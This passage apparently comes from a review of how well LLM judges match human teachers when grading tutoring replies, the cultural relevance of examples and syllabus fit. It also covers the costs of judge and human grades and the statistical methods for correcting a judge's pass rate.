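Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was about 0.29 for physical science, 0.47 for life science and 0.49 for Earth science. In one lesson, Grade 3 students build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because the students predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts them to use ideas such as force, so it could turn into a craft activity. No judge could agree with both experts, so the rubric needs a rule on whether a lesson must name the scientific idea.

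### Comparing human and LLM tutors

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared 210 pairs of dialogues about mathematics word problems. In each pair, one tutor was a person and the other was MWPTutor, an LLM with added controls to prevent wrong feedback. The same language model played the student in both. Five people judged each pair on engagement, empathy, scaffolding (helping the student reach the answer without revealing it) and conciseness. They did not know that any of the dialogues involved an LLM.

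The educators preferred the LLM tutor on all four qualities, though the difference for engagement was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B compared the same pairs in both orders and preferred the LLM tutor by a far larger margin. But the judges' scores for individual pairs correlated only weakly with the educators' scores, so they were little help in finding the dialogues in which the human tutor had done better, which are the ones a developer could learn most from.

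Some of the weak correlation must come from the educators, who often disagreed with one another. They also saw only the first five turns of each dialogue, which is very little for judging conciseness. MWPTutor's full dialogues were longer than the human tutor's in 135 of the 210 pairs, but the educators still rated MWPTutor more concise.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with more experienced tutors. Eight university students, who had tutored mathematics for an average of 35 months, graded 40 replies to pupils' mistakes. Six of them graded each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. GPT-4o graded the same replies ten times, and the researchers averaged its scores. The rank correlation between the tutors' averages and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.54 for usefulness, 0.79 for caring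 and 0.53 for sounding human.

The researchers used GPT-4o to grade its own replies and those of expert teachers. When GPT-4o had guidance drawn from real tutoring conversations, which it had extracted itself, its replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts'. The correlation of 0.71 gives this result limited support, because a judge can rank a mixed set of replies much as tutors do and still give every LLM reply an extra half point. Using Grok 4 Fast as the judge led to the same conclusion, so GPT-4o's preference for its own writing cannot be the whole explanation. But Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found that judges from three developers all favoured an LLM tutor more than educators did. It would be more direct to compare the tutors' own average grades for the experts' replies and for GPT-4o's, using more than 40 replies.

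### The seven comparisons together

| Study | Human graders | Graded by both | LLM judge | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (MRBench) | 4 computer science postgraduates | 1,596 replies | Prometheus 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Kappa 0.71 | Correlations mostly negative |
| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | 35 people with teaching experience | 210 pairs of dialogues | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-405B | Low | Weak correlations |
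| He and colleagues | 2 science education experts | 324 ratings of curriculum units | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kappa 0.29 to 0.49 | Experts accepted 37% to 87% of ratings |
| Cho and colleagues | 8 mathematics tutors | 40 replies | GPT-4o | ICC 0.77 and 0.81 for the average of six tutors | Spearman 0.71 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 researchers in AI and education | 180 messages | gpt-oss-120b | Alpha 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
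| Gai and colleagues | 3 teaching assistants | 200 replies | MiniMax-M2.7 | Weighted kappa 0.32 | Spearman 0.57 |
| Farinas and colleagues | 3 raters | 43 answers | GPT-5.4 | Weighted kappa 0.87 (groundedness), 0.60 (correctness) | Weighted kappa 0.40 (groundedness), 0.14 (correctness) |

The last two columns mix several measures, so they can't be used to rank the studies. For example, the Java assistants' agreement with each other is a kappa (0.32), while their agreement with the judge is a correlation (0.57), so these figures don't show that they agreed more with the judge. The assistants' kappa was also low because they gave nearly every reply top marks on three of the five qualities. On the two qualities where marks varied more, kappa was 0.71 for leaving the student something to do and 0.57 for diagnosis.

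The ICCs of 0.77 and 0.81 correspond to about 0.36 and 0.42 for a single tutor, so a school that replaced GPT-4o with one tutor would get less reliable grades than those in this study.

### Are visible acts easier to grade?

Zhao and colleagues' LLM judge had no special difficulty with a quality that is less visible in the text. Its agreement with people was 0.94 on whether a response addressed the student's mistake and 0.79 on the less visible question of whether it left the student real work. But people also agreed less with one another on the second question. The judge's agreement with people was 0.06 below people's agreement with one another on the first question and only 0.02 below it on the second.

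The experienced tutors' grades allow a better test, because noise in human grades puts a limit on how well any judge can match them. If the reliability of the human average is R, even a perfect judge would have a correlation with it of only about √R. The table applies this to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, averaging the reliabilities of the study's two sets of 20 replies:

| Quality | Reliability of the tutors' average | Approximate limit | Judge's correlation | Share of the limit |
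|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 97% |
| Sounding human | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Usefulness | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 68% |

The tutors agreed with each other as much on usefulness as on caring, but GPT-4o matched their grades much better on caring. Noise in the tutors' grades therefore can't explain why GPT-4o did worse on usefulness. The tutors apparently noticed something that GPT-4o missed or weighed differently. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 40 replies. The approximate 95 percent intervals for the rank correlations are 0.27 to 0.73 for usefulness and 0.62 to 0.88 for caring.

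Caring is often obvious from wording such as "Good effort!" at the start of a reply, but to judge usefulness as the study defined it, the grader has to predict whether the reply would lead the student to find and correct the mistake. Similarly, the self-answered question in Zhao and colleagues' chemistry dialogue was visible, but the judge also had to work out what remained for the student to do.

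Contrary to the expected pattern, GPT-5 was right slightly less often in AITutor-EvalKit about whether a tutor had identified the student's mistake than about whether it had given good guidance. This may be because a tutor can point to a mistake indirectly with a well-chosen question, and the grader then has to find the mistake before recognising that the question is about it.

None of the seven studies graded clarity for a student at a stated grade level. Their results suggest that an LLM judge would be better at the vocabulary check for the loan problem, where it can compare words with a list, than at judging whether a Grade 5 student could redo the calculation with a different loan. An evaluator would need teachers' grades on both criteria to test this.

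### Better judges, clearer rubrics or easier items

Agreement between LLM judges and people rose from mostly negative correlations in MRBench (2024) to 0.79 or more in EduFair-Bench (2026), but nearly everything else changed along with the models. MRBench's judges had short definitions and a three-point scale, whereas gpt-oss-120b in EduFair-Bench had detailed yes-or-no criteria. The dialogues, subjects and measures of agreement also differed. Agreement among the people rose too, from 0.71 to between 0.81 and 1.00, which a better LLM judge could not have caused. At least some of the improvement must therefore have come from the rubric, the graders' training, the choice of dialogues or the way the researchers measured agreement.

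Other studies come closer to isolating each cause:

- **Better judges.** In AITutor-EvalKit, GPT-5 labelled the same replies far more accurately than Prometheus 2, but it was still wrong about a third of the time.
- **Clearer rubrics.** Oak's more detailed prompt brought the same model closer to the teachers, though the size of the gain is uncertain. In MisconceptDialogue, too, the criterion affected the scores more than the choice of judge did.
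- **Easier items.** Farinas and colleagues used the same judge, rubric and questions for both versions of JAMN Bot. With the better answers, the judge's kappa for correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and it gave the same score as the people on 30 of the 43 answers instead of 18. Kappa for groundedness hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39.

Farinas and colleagues conclude that agreement on correctness rises with the quality of the answers. Two sets of 43 answers are not enough to establish that, but the change was large. The better answers were not noticeably easier for people to grade, as their alpha for correctness was 0.69 on the first set and 0.64 on the second. Only the judge did better, perhaps because it had been giving too much credit to bad answers and now had fewer of them to grade. A judge validated on a good chatbot may therefore work much less well on a bad one.

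To separate the effects properly, a researcher could have an older and a newer judge grade the same new responses, each with a short rubric and a detailed one. Suppose their agreement with teachers was as follows:

| | Short rubric | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Older judge** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Newer judge** | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The newer judge adds 0.15 to agreement with teachers when used with the short rubric, and the detailed rubric adds 0.10 when used with the older judge. Together they add 0.40, 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. In this example, a detailed rubric helps much more when the judge can follow it, and a study that changed only the judge or only the rubric would underestimate the value of both. The researcher could then calculate the table separately for strong and weak chatbots, and for responses on which the teachers were unanimous or divided. If the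 newer judge's lead disappeared on the weak chatbots' responses, its high overall agreement would mostly reflect how many easy responses the sample contained.

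## Judging local relevance

Neither the Nepal study nor any of those seven comparisons tested whether an LLM judge can tell if an example suits students in a particular place.

A judge could fail at this even with a good rubric, because the rubric may require knowledge the judge lacks. Rupees, the name Sita and the autumn festival of Dashain appear often enough in text about Nepal for a model to learn that they are common there, but how people use them is harder to learn from text. Suppose a chatbot writes the loan problem about a family that borrows 50,000 rupees for coloured powder to throw at Dashain. Each detail is Nepali on its own, but people throw coloured powder at Holi, in spring. A judge that looks for local words would pass the response, even though a Grade 5 student would find it odd.

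Language models make this kind of mistake. In one AI-written story for AmaXhosa readers in South Africa, *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, appeared as a food. Another model, adapting an American problem about rose bushes for India, wrote about gulab jamun plants with eight thorns on each gulab jamun. *Gulab* means rose, but gulab jamun is a fried sweet in syrup.

### Five African communities

The dance comes from the most detailed test so far, *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 people from five communities assessed 199 illustrated stories, about 40 for each community. The communities were the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa, and the Xichangana of Mozambique. Seven language models wrote the stories, in Portuguese for the Xichangana and in English for everyone else. The stories were about everyday life with diabetes,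 such as diet and exercise, not school subjects.

These representatives trained for a week on 20 practice stories. They then worked alone, marking each passage or part of a picture that affected their judgment and giving every story a score from 0 to 100. In group discussions afterwards, they explained their reasons. The researchers sorted the details people noticed into five categories, which would also work as a checklist for the loan problem:

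| Category | What it covers | A question for the loan problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Referential** | Names, foods, places, objects, institutions | Is the currency rupees? |
| **Procedural** | How people carry out everyday activities | Do local lenders charge interest by the year or by the month? |
| **Contextual** | Whether a detail suits the occasion, time or purpose | Would a family borrow this much for this festival? |
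| **Socio-geographic** | Homes, markets, clinics, roads and other local conditions | Is there a bank within reach of the village? |
| **Linguistic register** | Dialect, tone, forms of address | Would a child here call her mother that? |

A judge can answer the first question by recognising a word, but the others depend on how people live. One Hausa story recommended boiling *tuwo shinkafa* instead of frying it, although the representatives would never fry that dish. A Xichangana representative objected to a character who wore a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful there. Some stories had no wrong details but were so generic that they could have come from anywhere.

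Five LLM judges (Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen-3.5) then scored the same stories with the same scale and a list of things to look for, but with no examples from the communities. The researchers averaged three runs of each judge. Noise in the people's scores limits how closely any judge can correlate with them, and the table includes the approximate limit.

| Community | Raters | People's average score | Approximate limit | Judges' correlations with people | Judges' average minus people's |
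|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for 25 comparisons. The judges may still have done better than chance, because with 40 stories a correlation had to exceed about 0.47 to pass the corrected test. The best judge's correlation was 0.40, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.63. Even the top of that range is below the bottom of the range for every judge on the Luo stories.

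GPT-5.5 and the representatives gave the AmaXhosa stories the same average score, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.28. Comparing averages would not have revealed this weak correlation.

The Xichangana result is the most worrying for anyone comparing chatbots across regions. On average, the representatives gave the Kikuyu stories 52 points more than the Xichangana ones, while GPT-5.5 gave both sets about 61. Some of the 52 points may be due to the Xichangana panel grading more harshly, since no one scored stories from both communities. But the Xichangana representatives had specific complaints, including Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. An LLM judge could easily give fluent Brazilian Portuguese a high score without detecting that it was wrong for Mozambique.

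The choice of judge affected the correlation much less than the community did. The smaller Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, had the highest correlation of the five judges on the AmaXhosa stories and nearly the highest on the Luo stories. GPT-5.5 was not clearly better than the other judges for any community.

Ochieng and colleagues also compared the passages that LLM judges and people marked as fitting the culture. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious marks, was 0.09 when passage and category both had to match exactly, and 0.46 when only the category had to match. The judges tended to mark whole sentences where people marked a phrase, which accounts for some of the difference. The comparison left out details that people thought were wrong, so it can't show whether the judges noticed when details were misused.

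The scores covered both pictures and text. People objected to 26 percent of the picture details they marked and 14 percent of the text details, so a judge might do better on a chatbot's written explanations than it did here.

### American problems rewritten for India

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) used material much closer to school. They had seven small language models rewrite American mathematics word problems for Indian readers. Five people, from Chhattisgarh, West Bengal, Maharashtra, Delhi and Kerala, graded the cultural relevance of 50 rewritten problems from each model on a scale from 0 to 5. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also served as judges.

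Human graders' scores averaged 2.1 across the seven models, while both LLM judges averaged 3.2. A 2 means that the model only replaced names, and a 3 means that it also changed the surrounding context to fit Indian usage. The judges therefore typically credited one more step than people did. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the judges overvalue swapped names, but they did not test this directly. The averages are consistent with their explanation. In one rewritten problem, a shopkeeper called Rohan sells CDs on Diwali. The name and festival are Indian, but selling CDs has no connection with Diwali.

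The judges overrated the worst model the most. People gave Llama 3.2 1B an average of 0.75, between no adaptation and nonsense, while the judges gave it 2.7 and 3.2. The Mistral judge's seven averages were all within 0.2 points of one another, so it barely distinguished models that people rated almost two points apart. The judges' averages may cover more problems than the 50 per model that people graded, but chance differences between samples would not produce gaps this large. Self-preference is also an unlikely cause, since each judge overrated its own rewrites less than the average model's.

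These judges were small even by 2025 standards, so the size of their error is weak evidence about current judges. But the small Qwen's results in Africa suggest that model size may not be the main problem.

The human grades have weaknesses too. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the model, and the instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. In their examples, a problem about coins was graded 2 because only the name had changed, but a problem about hours of sleep was graded 5 with only the names changed, probably because sleep needs no further adaptation. The question about prime numbers raises the same difficulty, and a separate "not applicable" mark would have been clearer.

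The graders also judged relevance to India as a whole. One model used foods mostly from four states and none from the northeast. No grader came from the northeast either, so the panel was unlikely to mark the model down for leaving them out.

### A judge harsher than native speakers

LLM judges are sometimes stricter than humans about culture. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built tutors that teach ten African languages to English speakers. Native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored the same sample of lessons, and the native speakers gave higher scores on most criteria. The gap was especially large for teaching quality and for accuracy of language and culture.

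The rubric may explain part of this. To get the top mark for accuracy, a lesson needs flawless language and relevant cultural nuances, such as the right form of address. A lesson that only explains the word for "table" may not need these nuances. A judge that applies the rubric literally would still mark it down, while a native speaker might not. Because language and culture share one criterion, readers can't tell from the scores which one GPT-5.2 graded harshly.

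This result and the one from India rule out a simple correction, such as subtracting a point from every LLM judge's score for local relevance. Even within the five-community study, the same judge was 15 points too low for one community and 36 too high for another.

### Giving the judge an answer to compare

The best results come from a study in which the judges had much less to work out themselves. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 original riddles, each with a short reference answer, from 62 communities for *CulturalRiddles*. In one German riddle, the solver must name "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, and the answer is *Schicksalstag*, the "day of fate".

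Native speakers marked language models' answers, and two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked many of the same answers with the same information. On 4,018 answers that two people had marked, the people agreed with each other about correctness at a kappa of 0.80. The judges agreed with the people at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81.

Marking an answer to a riddle takes less cultural knowledge than solving the riddle, provided the judge has the reference answer. For example, a riddle from Goa asks for a layered sweet made at Christmas. GPT-5.5 answered *kuswar*, which is a platter of Christmas sweets. A judge without the reference answer might make the same association and accept this, but a judge given the answer, *bebinca*, can see that the two differ.

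The Igbo study is consistent with this explanation. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked language models about the customs of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option for 97 percent of multiple-choice questions, but when it explained the same customs in its own words, only 26 percent of its explanations were fully correct. It could often recognise a right answer that it could not produce, although it may also have eliminated implausible options.

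The same model then judged 1,238 explanations by seven other models. Its weighted kappa with a native-speaking linguist was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural knowledge, which it graded too leniently. The second figure is uncertain because the linguist was the only human grader and gave nearly every explanation zero for knowledge, which lowers kappa through the prevalence problem. Prevalence cannot explain the leniency, but a judge that often gets the customs wrong itself is poorly placed to notice other models' mistakes about them.

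A reference answer probably helps judges, but this is unproven because no study ran the same judge with and without one. It isn't always necessary, since all five judges did well on the Luo stories without one.

It is also not a complete solution, because an example can be right without matching the reference. In the riddle study, each judge rejected 25 to 29 percent of the answers that native speakers accepted as valid alternatives, compared with about 5 percent of the answers those speakers simply marked correct. A judge given a list of approved examples for Nepal could likewise fail a good example because it isn't on the list. Short notes on how people use things would probably work better. For Dashain, a local teacher might write that it falls in autumn, that families often buy new clothes and meat for it, and that throwing coloured powder belongs to Holi.

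### Community, language and agreement among locals

Several other explanations for the mixed results are possible, and the five-community study makes some of them less likely.

The language of the text does not fully explain these differences. The AmaXhosa and Luo stories were both in English, yet the judges did worst on one and best on the other. In the Igbo study, the judge graded the language well but the culture badly in the same responses. On the riddles, agreement between the judges and people (kappa) was 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan but 0.65 for Swahili, which has far more speakers than either. A large number of speakers, or a lot of text online, does not guarantee that a judge will be reliable in a language.

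Disagreement among local people does not explain much of the judges' poor match with local scores either. It limits how closely any judge can match those scores, but most judges were far below that limit. The Kikuyu and Luo representatives agreed about equally well within each group (intraclass correlations of 0.60 and 0.63 for a single rater), yet the judges matched the Luo scores much better. Even within Kenya, where both communities live, a school system that tested a judge with one community could not assume that it would work for the other.

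The Xichangana stories' scores varied little, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. This may explain the judges' low correlations on those stories, but it does not explain why the judges' averages were 36 to 45 points too high.

### When judges disagree with each other

Disagreement between LLM judges helped to find difficult cases in the riddle study. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two native speakers disagreed 27 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent when the judges agreed.

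Agreement between judges was less informative, since the two riddle judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. On the Xichangana stories, the five judges' averages were within 9 points of one another, but all were at least 36 points too high. On the AmaXhosa stories, the averages were further apart, but some were almost exactly right. An evaluator who used agreement among judges to decide which stories people should grade first would have chosen the AmaXhosa stories, even though the Xichangana stories needed them more.

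A more direct check is to have a local teacher write pairs of responses that use the same local word, once correctly and once incorrectly. The family in the loan problem could buy new clothes for Dashain in one version and coloured powder to throw in the other. A third version could replace the rupees with dollars. Suppose that for 40 such sets the judge gives these results:

| Version | Passed | Failed |
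|---|---|---|
| Local detail used correctly | 38 | 2 |
| Same detail misused | 30 | 10 |
| Foreign currency | 1 | 39 |

This judge can detect foreign currency, such as dollars, in a chatbot's responses, but it misses three-quarters of the misused details, so its grades would be nearly useless for telling whether the Nepali examples make sense. The evaluator should repeat the test with teachers from each region where students will use the chatbot.

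### Fit to the syllabus

Neither these five studies nor the seven comparisons on tutoring test whether an LLM judge can tell if a response fits the syllabus. Oak compared its judge with teachers only on the wrong options in quiz questions.

Syllabus fit should be easier for an LLM judge to assess than whether an example is locally right, because an evaluator can put the relevant syllabus page in the prompt, while much of what makes an example locally right is not written anywhere. A judge can still fail to use what is in its prompt, as Gemma 3 did with the question about insulin. It might also rate a whole response as suitable for the students because it contains local detail.

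The loan problem offers a simple way to check whether a judge keeps the two apart:

| Response | Fits the place | Fits the Grade 5 syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| "She pays 10 rupees a year for every 100 rupees she borrows." | Yes | Yes |
| "She pays 10 dollars a year for every 100 dollars she borrows." | No | Yes |
| "I = Prt, where P is 50,000 rupees." | Yes | No |
| "I = Prt, where P is 50,000 dollars." | No | No |

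The evaluator asks about each quality in a separate call. If the judge fails the second response for syllabus fit, the dollars have affected a grade that should depend only on the mathematics. If it passes the third, it may be giving credit for the rupees, or it may not be using the syllabus at all. The fourth response helps separate these explanations, because a judge that isn't using the syllabus would probably pass it too.

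The two qualities can also conflict. If lenders in a district charge interest by the month, the most realistic loan problem may need a step that Grade 5 students have not learned. A teacher can either simplify the loan or explain the extra step, but a judge cannot report the conflict if the rubric combines both qualities in one relevance score.

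## Combining the two kinds of grade, and what they cost

Teachers still have to give some grades, such as those for local relevance, but few evaluators can pay them to read every response. The number of human grades an evaluator should buy depends on what each kind of grade costs and how much an LLM judge's grades add to those from teachers.

### What teachers cost

The main cost of a human grade is paying for the grader's time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people and language models at labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. Crowdworkers earning £9 an hour labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each, which works out at about 25 seconds per comment. GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent per comment.

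Teachers have more to read and usually earn more. Their pay varies widely between countries, so the totals below are based on assumed figures, which evaluators should replace with their own. If a teacher earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes to grade a response on four criteria (the three clarity checks and local relevance), one teacher's grades for one response cost $1. If two teachers grade every response and a third settles the 10 percent on which they disagree, the cost is $2.10 per response. Training takes five hours and costs another $100 per teacher.

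For 500 responses, the evaluator pays $300 to train three teachers and $1,050 for their grades. Grading 50,000 responses takes 5,250 hours, so the evaluator might need 20 teachers. Training and grading would then cost $107,000 in total.

Much of this cost recurs with each new chatbot. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models on business decisions, warns that adding newer models is only feasible if the whole study is repeated, because the organisers lose access to the original experts.

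### What a judge costs

Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Suppose each of the four criteria has its own call, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500. Each response then takes 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Anthropic's *Pricing* page offers half price for batches of requests that can wait. At the batch prices of December 2026, the costs are:

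| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One response | 50,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $0.0007 | $35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.014 | $700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $0.056 | $2,800 |

The length of the judge's reply is the hardest part of the cost to predict, because many models reason before they answer and the evaluator pays for the reasoning too. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared rubric judges, they found that on rating scales Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 680 reasoning tokens per verdict and GPT-5.6 Luna about 90. Running every call three times would triple the cost.

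Token prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 percent in July 2026, to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI now lists GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents.

An LLM judge also needs human work. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours on the prompts at $50 an hour. Teachers grade 400 responses, half for tuning the judge and half for testing it. Later the model changes, and teachers grade 200 new responses to check the new version.

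| | 500 responses | 50,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Teachers grade everything** | | |
| Training | $300 | $2,000 |
| Grading | $1,050 | $105,000 |
| Total | $1,350 | $107,000 |
| **Judge grades everything** | | |
| Prompt development | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Training three teachers | $300 | $300 |
| Calibration and test sets | $840 | $840 |
| One recheck | $420 | $420 |
| Fable 5.2, one run | $28 | $2,800 |
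| Total | $2,588 | $5,360 |

Under these assumptions, the LLM judge becomes cheaper than human graders at about 1,100 responses. It isn't worth using for 500, because setting it up requires humans to grade 600.

Each further change of model requires another check. If only the judge's model changes, the evaluator can reuse the old human grades and pay for little more than the tokens. But if the chatbot changes, its responses may be unlike those the teachers graded, so new human grades are safer. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, study this problem for judges trained on graded responses.

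The comparison for 50,000 responses is somewhat unfair to the teachers, because they don't have to grade every response. If a school only needs the chatbot's overall pass rate, and that rate is around 92 percent, a random sample of 700 responses will estimate it to within two percentage points. Having teachers grade the sample costs $1,770, a third of the judge's total. A judge is more useful if the evaluator needs to grade every response, find rare failures or compare many small groups, such as each subject at each grade level. It can also make an estimate from a sample of human grades more precise, though by less than one might expect.

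### Correcting a judge's pass rate

One way to combine the two kinds of grade is to have teachers measure how often the judge is wrong and then correct its pass rate. The lenient judge described earlier passed 98 percent of good responses and caught 40 percent of faulty ones. Suppose a judge has these error rates for clarity and passes 95 percent of 50,000 responses. Its passes include 98 percent of the clear responses and the 60 percent of unclear ones that it misses. If θ is the true share of clear responses, then

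0.95 = 0.98θ + 0.60(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation in general form:

θ = (p + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

Here p is the judge's pass rate, s₁ is the share of clear responses it passes (its sensitivity) and s₀ is the share of unclear responses it fails (its specificity). For this judge, θ = (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.38, or about 92 percent. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

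The corrected rate is uncertain because s₁ and s₀ are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

The judge grades n responses, and teachers grade m₁ clear and m₀ unclear responses for calibration. With n = 50,000 and m₁ = m₀ = 100, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points. A version of the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples runs from 86 to 100 percent.

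Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration responses, so more judge grades would not help. The corrected rate is especially sensitive to the judge's errors on clear responses, because so many responses are clear. If the judge had passed 96 of the 100 clear responses instead of 98, the corrected rate would be 97 percent instead of 92.

The correction's denominator, s₁ + s₀ − 1, is zero for a judge that passes responses at random, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable near that point. The denominator here is only 0.38. It was 0.84 in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had correctly classified 87 percent of the similar pairs and 97 percent of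 the others. The researchers recalculated the correction 10,000 times with slightly different error rates so that the final interval included the uncertainty in those rates.

Correcting a weak judge's grades can give a less precise estimate than using human grades alone. If teachers graded 200 randomly chosen responses and passed 184 of them, the interval from those grades alone would be 87 to 95 percent. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades alone, assuming unlimited judge grades. When 92 percent of responses are clear, a judge that is equally accurate on clear and unclear responses has to be right about 94 percent of the time to improve the estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between chatbots, was accurate enough to do so, though stronger models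 such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

With this correction, the calibration set does not need the same pass rate as the responses being evaluated. Teachers can grade more of the unclear responses, or the evaluator can reuse a set from another chatbot, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set and the responses being evaluated. Those rates may differ if, for example, planted faults are easier to spot than natural ones. If the judge caught 60 percent of the planted faults but only 40 percent of the natural ones, the corrected rate would be 95 percent instead of 92. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that can allow for different error rates in different groups of responses.

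### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's average over all the responses. It then adds the average difference between the human grade and the judge's grade on a random sample. Suppose teachers grade 200 of the 50,000 responses:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teachers pass** | 180 | 4 | 184 |
| **Teachers fail** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
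| **Total** | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Teachers passed 92 percent of the sample and the judge passed 95 percent, a difference of −3 points. The judge also passed 95 percent of all the responses, so the estimated pass rate for the full set is 95 − 3 = 92 percent. The margin of error is 3.6 points, which is about half that of the correction above but only slightly smaller than the 3.8 points from the teachers' grades alone.

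The sample has to be random. If the evaluator had chosen 100 clear and 100 unclear responses, teachers would have passed 50 percent of them and the judge 79 percent. The difference would have been −29 points, giving an estimate of 66 percent, which is far too low. Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in simulations where the calibration responses had a different pass rate from the rest.

The method can be improved by giving the judge's grades a weight, λ:

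estimate = H + λ(J<sub>all</sub> − J<sub>sample</sub>)

H is the teachers' average on the sample, and the two Js are the judge's averages on all the responses and on the sample. The difference between the Js indicates whether the sample was easier or harder than the full set. For example, if the judge passed 97 percent of the sample but 95 percent of all responses, the sample was probably a little easy, and the formula lowers the teachers' average. Setting λ to 1 gives the unweighted method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. With unlimited judge grades, the best λ is the covariance of the human and judge grades divided by the variance of the judge's grades, which is 0.55 for the table above.

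Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how much this can save. With the best weight and unlimited judge grades, the evaluator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human grades for the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. The saving is therefore at most ρ²:

| Correlation | Human grades saved | Grades needed instead of 700 |
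|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 525 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 357 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 133 |

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail grades and randomly chosen samples, no other unbiased method can do better without using more information about the individual responses.

The judge in the example agrees with teachers on 93 percent of responses, but its correlation with them is only 0.44, so using it reduces the number of human grades needed by at most 19 percent. A judge that failed 8 percent of responses at random would also have the right pass rate and would agree with the teachers 85 percent of the time, but using it would not reduce the number of human grades needed.

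In the study of five African communities, the judges' correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 on the Luo stories would save at most 67 to 79 percent of the human grades, compared with at most 7 to 16 percent for the AmaXhosa stories, where the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40. The judges scored the Xichangana stories about 40 points too high, but this would not bias the estimate, because the method uses the human sample to measure the error and then subtracts it. The saving would still be only 15 to 26 percent, because the judges were poor at telling better stories from worse ones.

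### When a judge can at most halve the work

Dorner and colleagues also found that a judge can reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half in one common situation, when its rate of agreement with people is at least 50 percent but no higher than the chatbot's true pass rate. The squared correlation is then at most 0.5, so however many responses the judge reads, the result is at best as precise as one from twice as many human grades.

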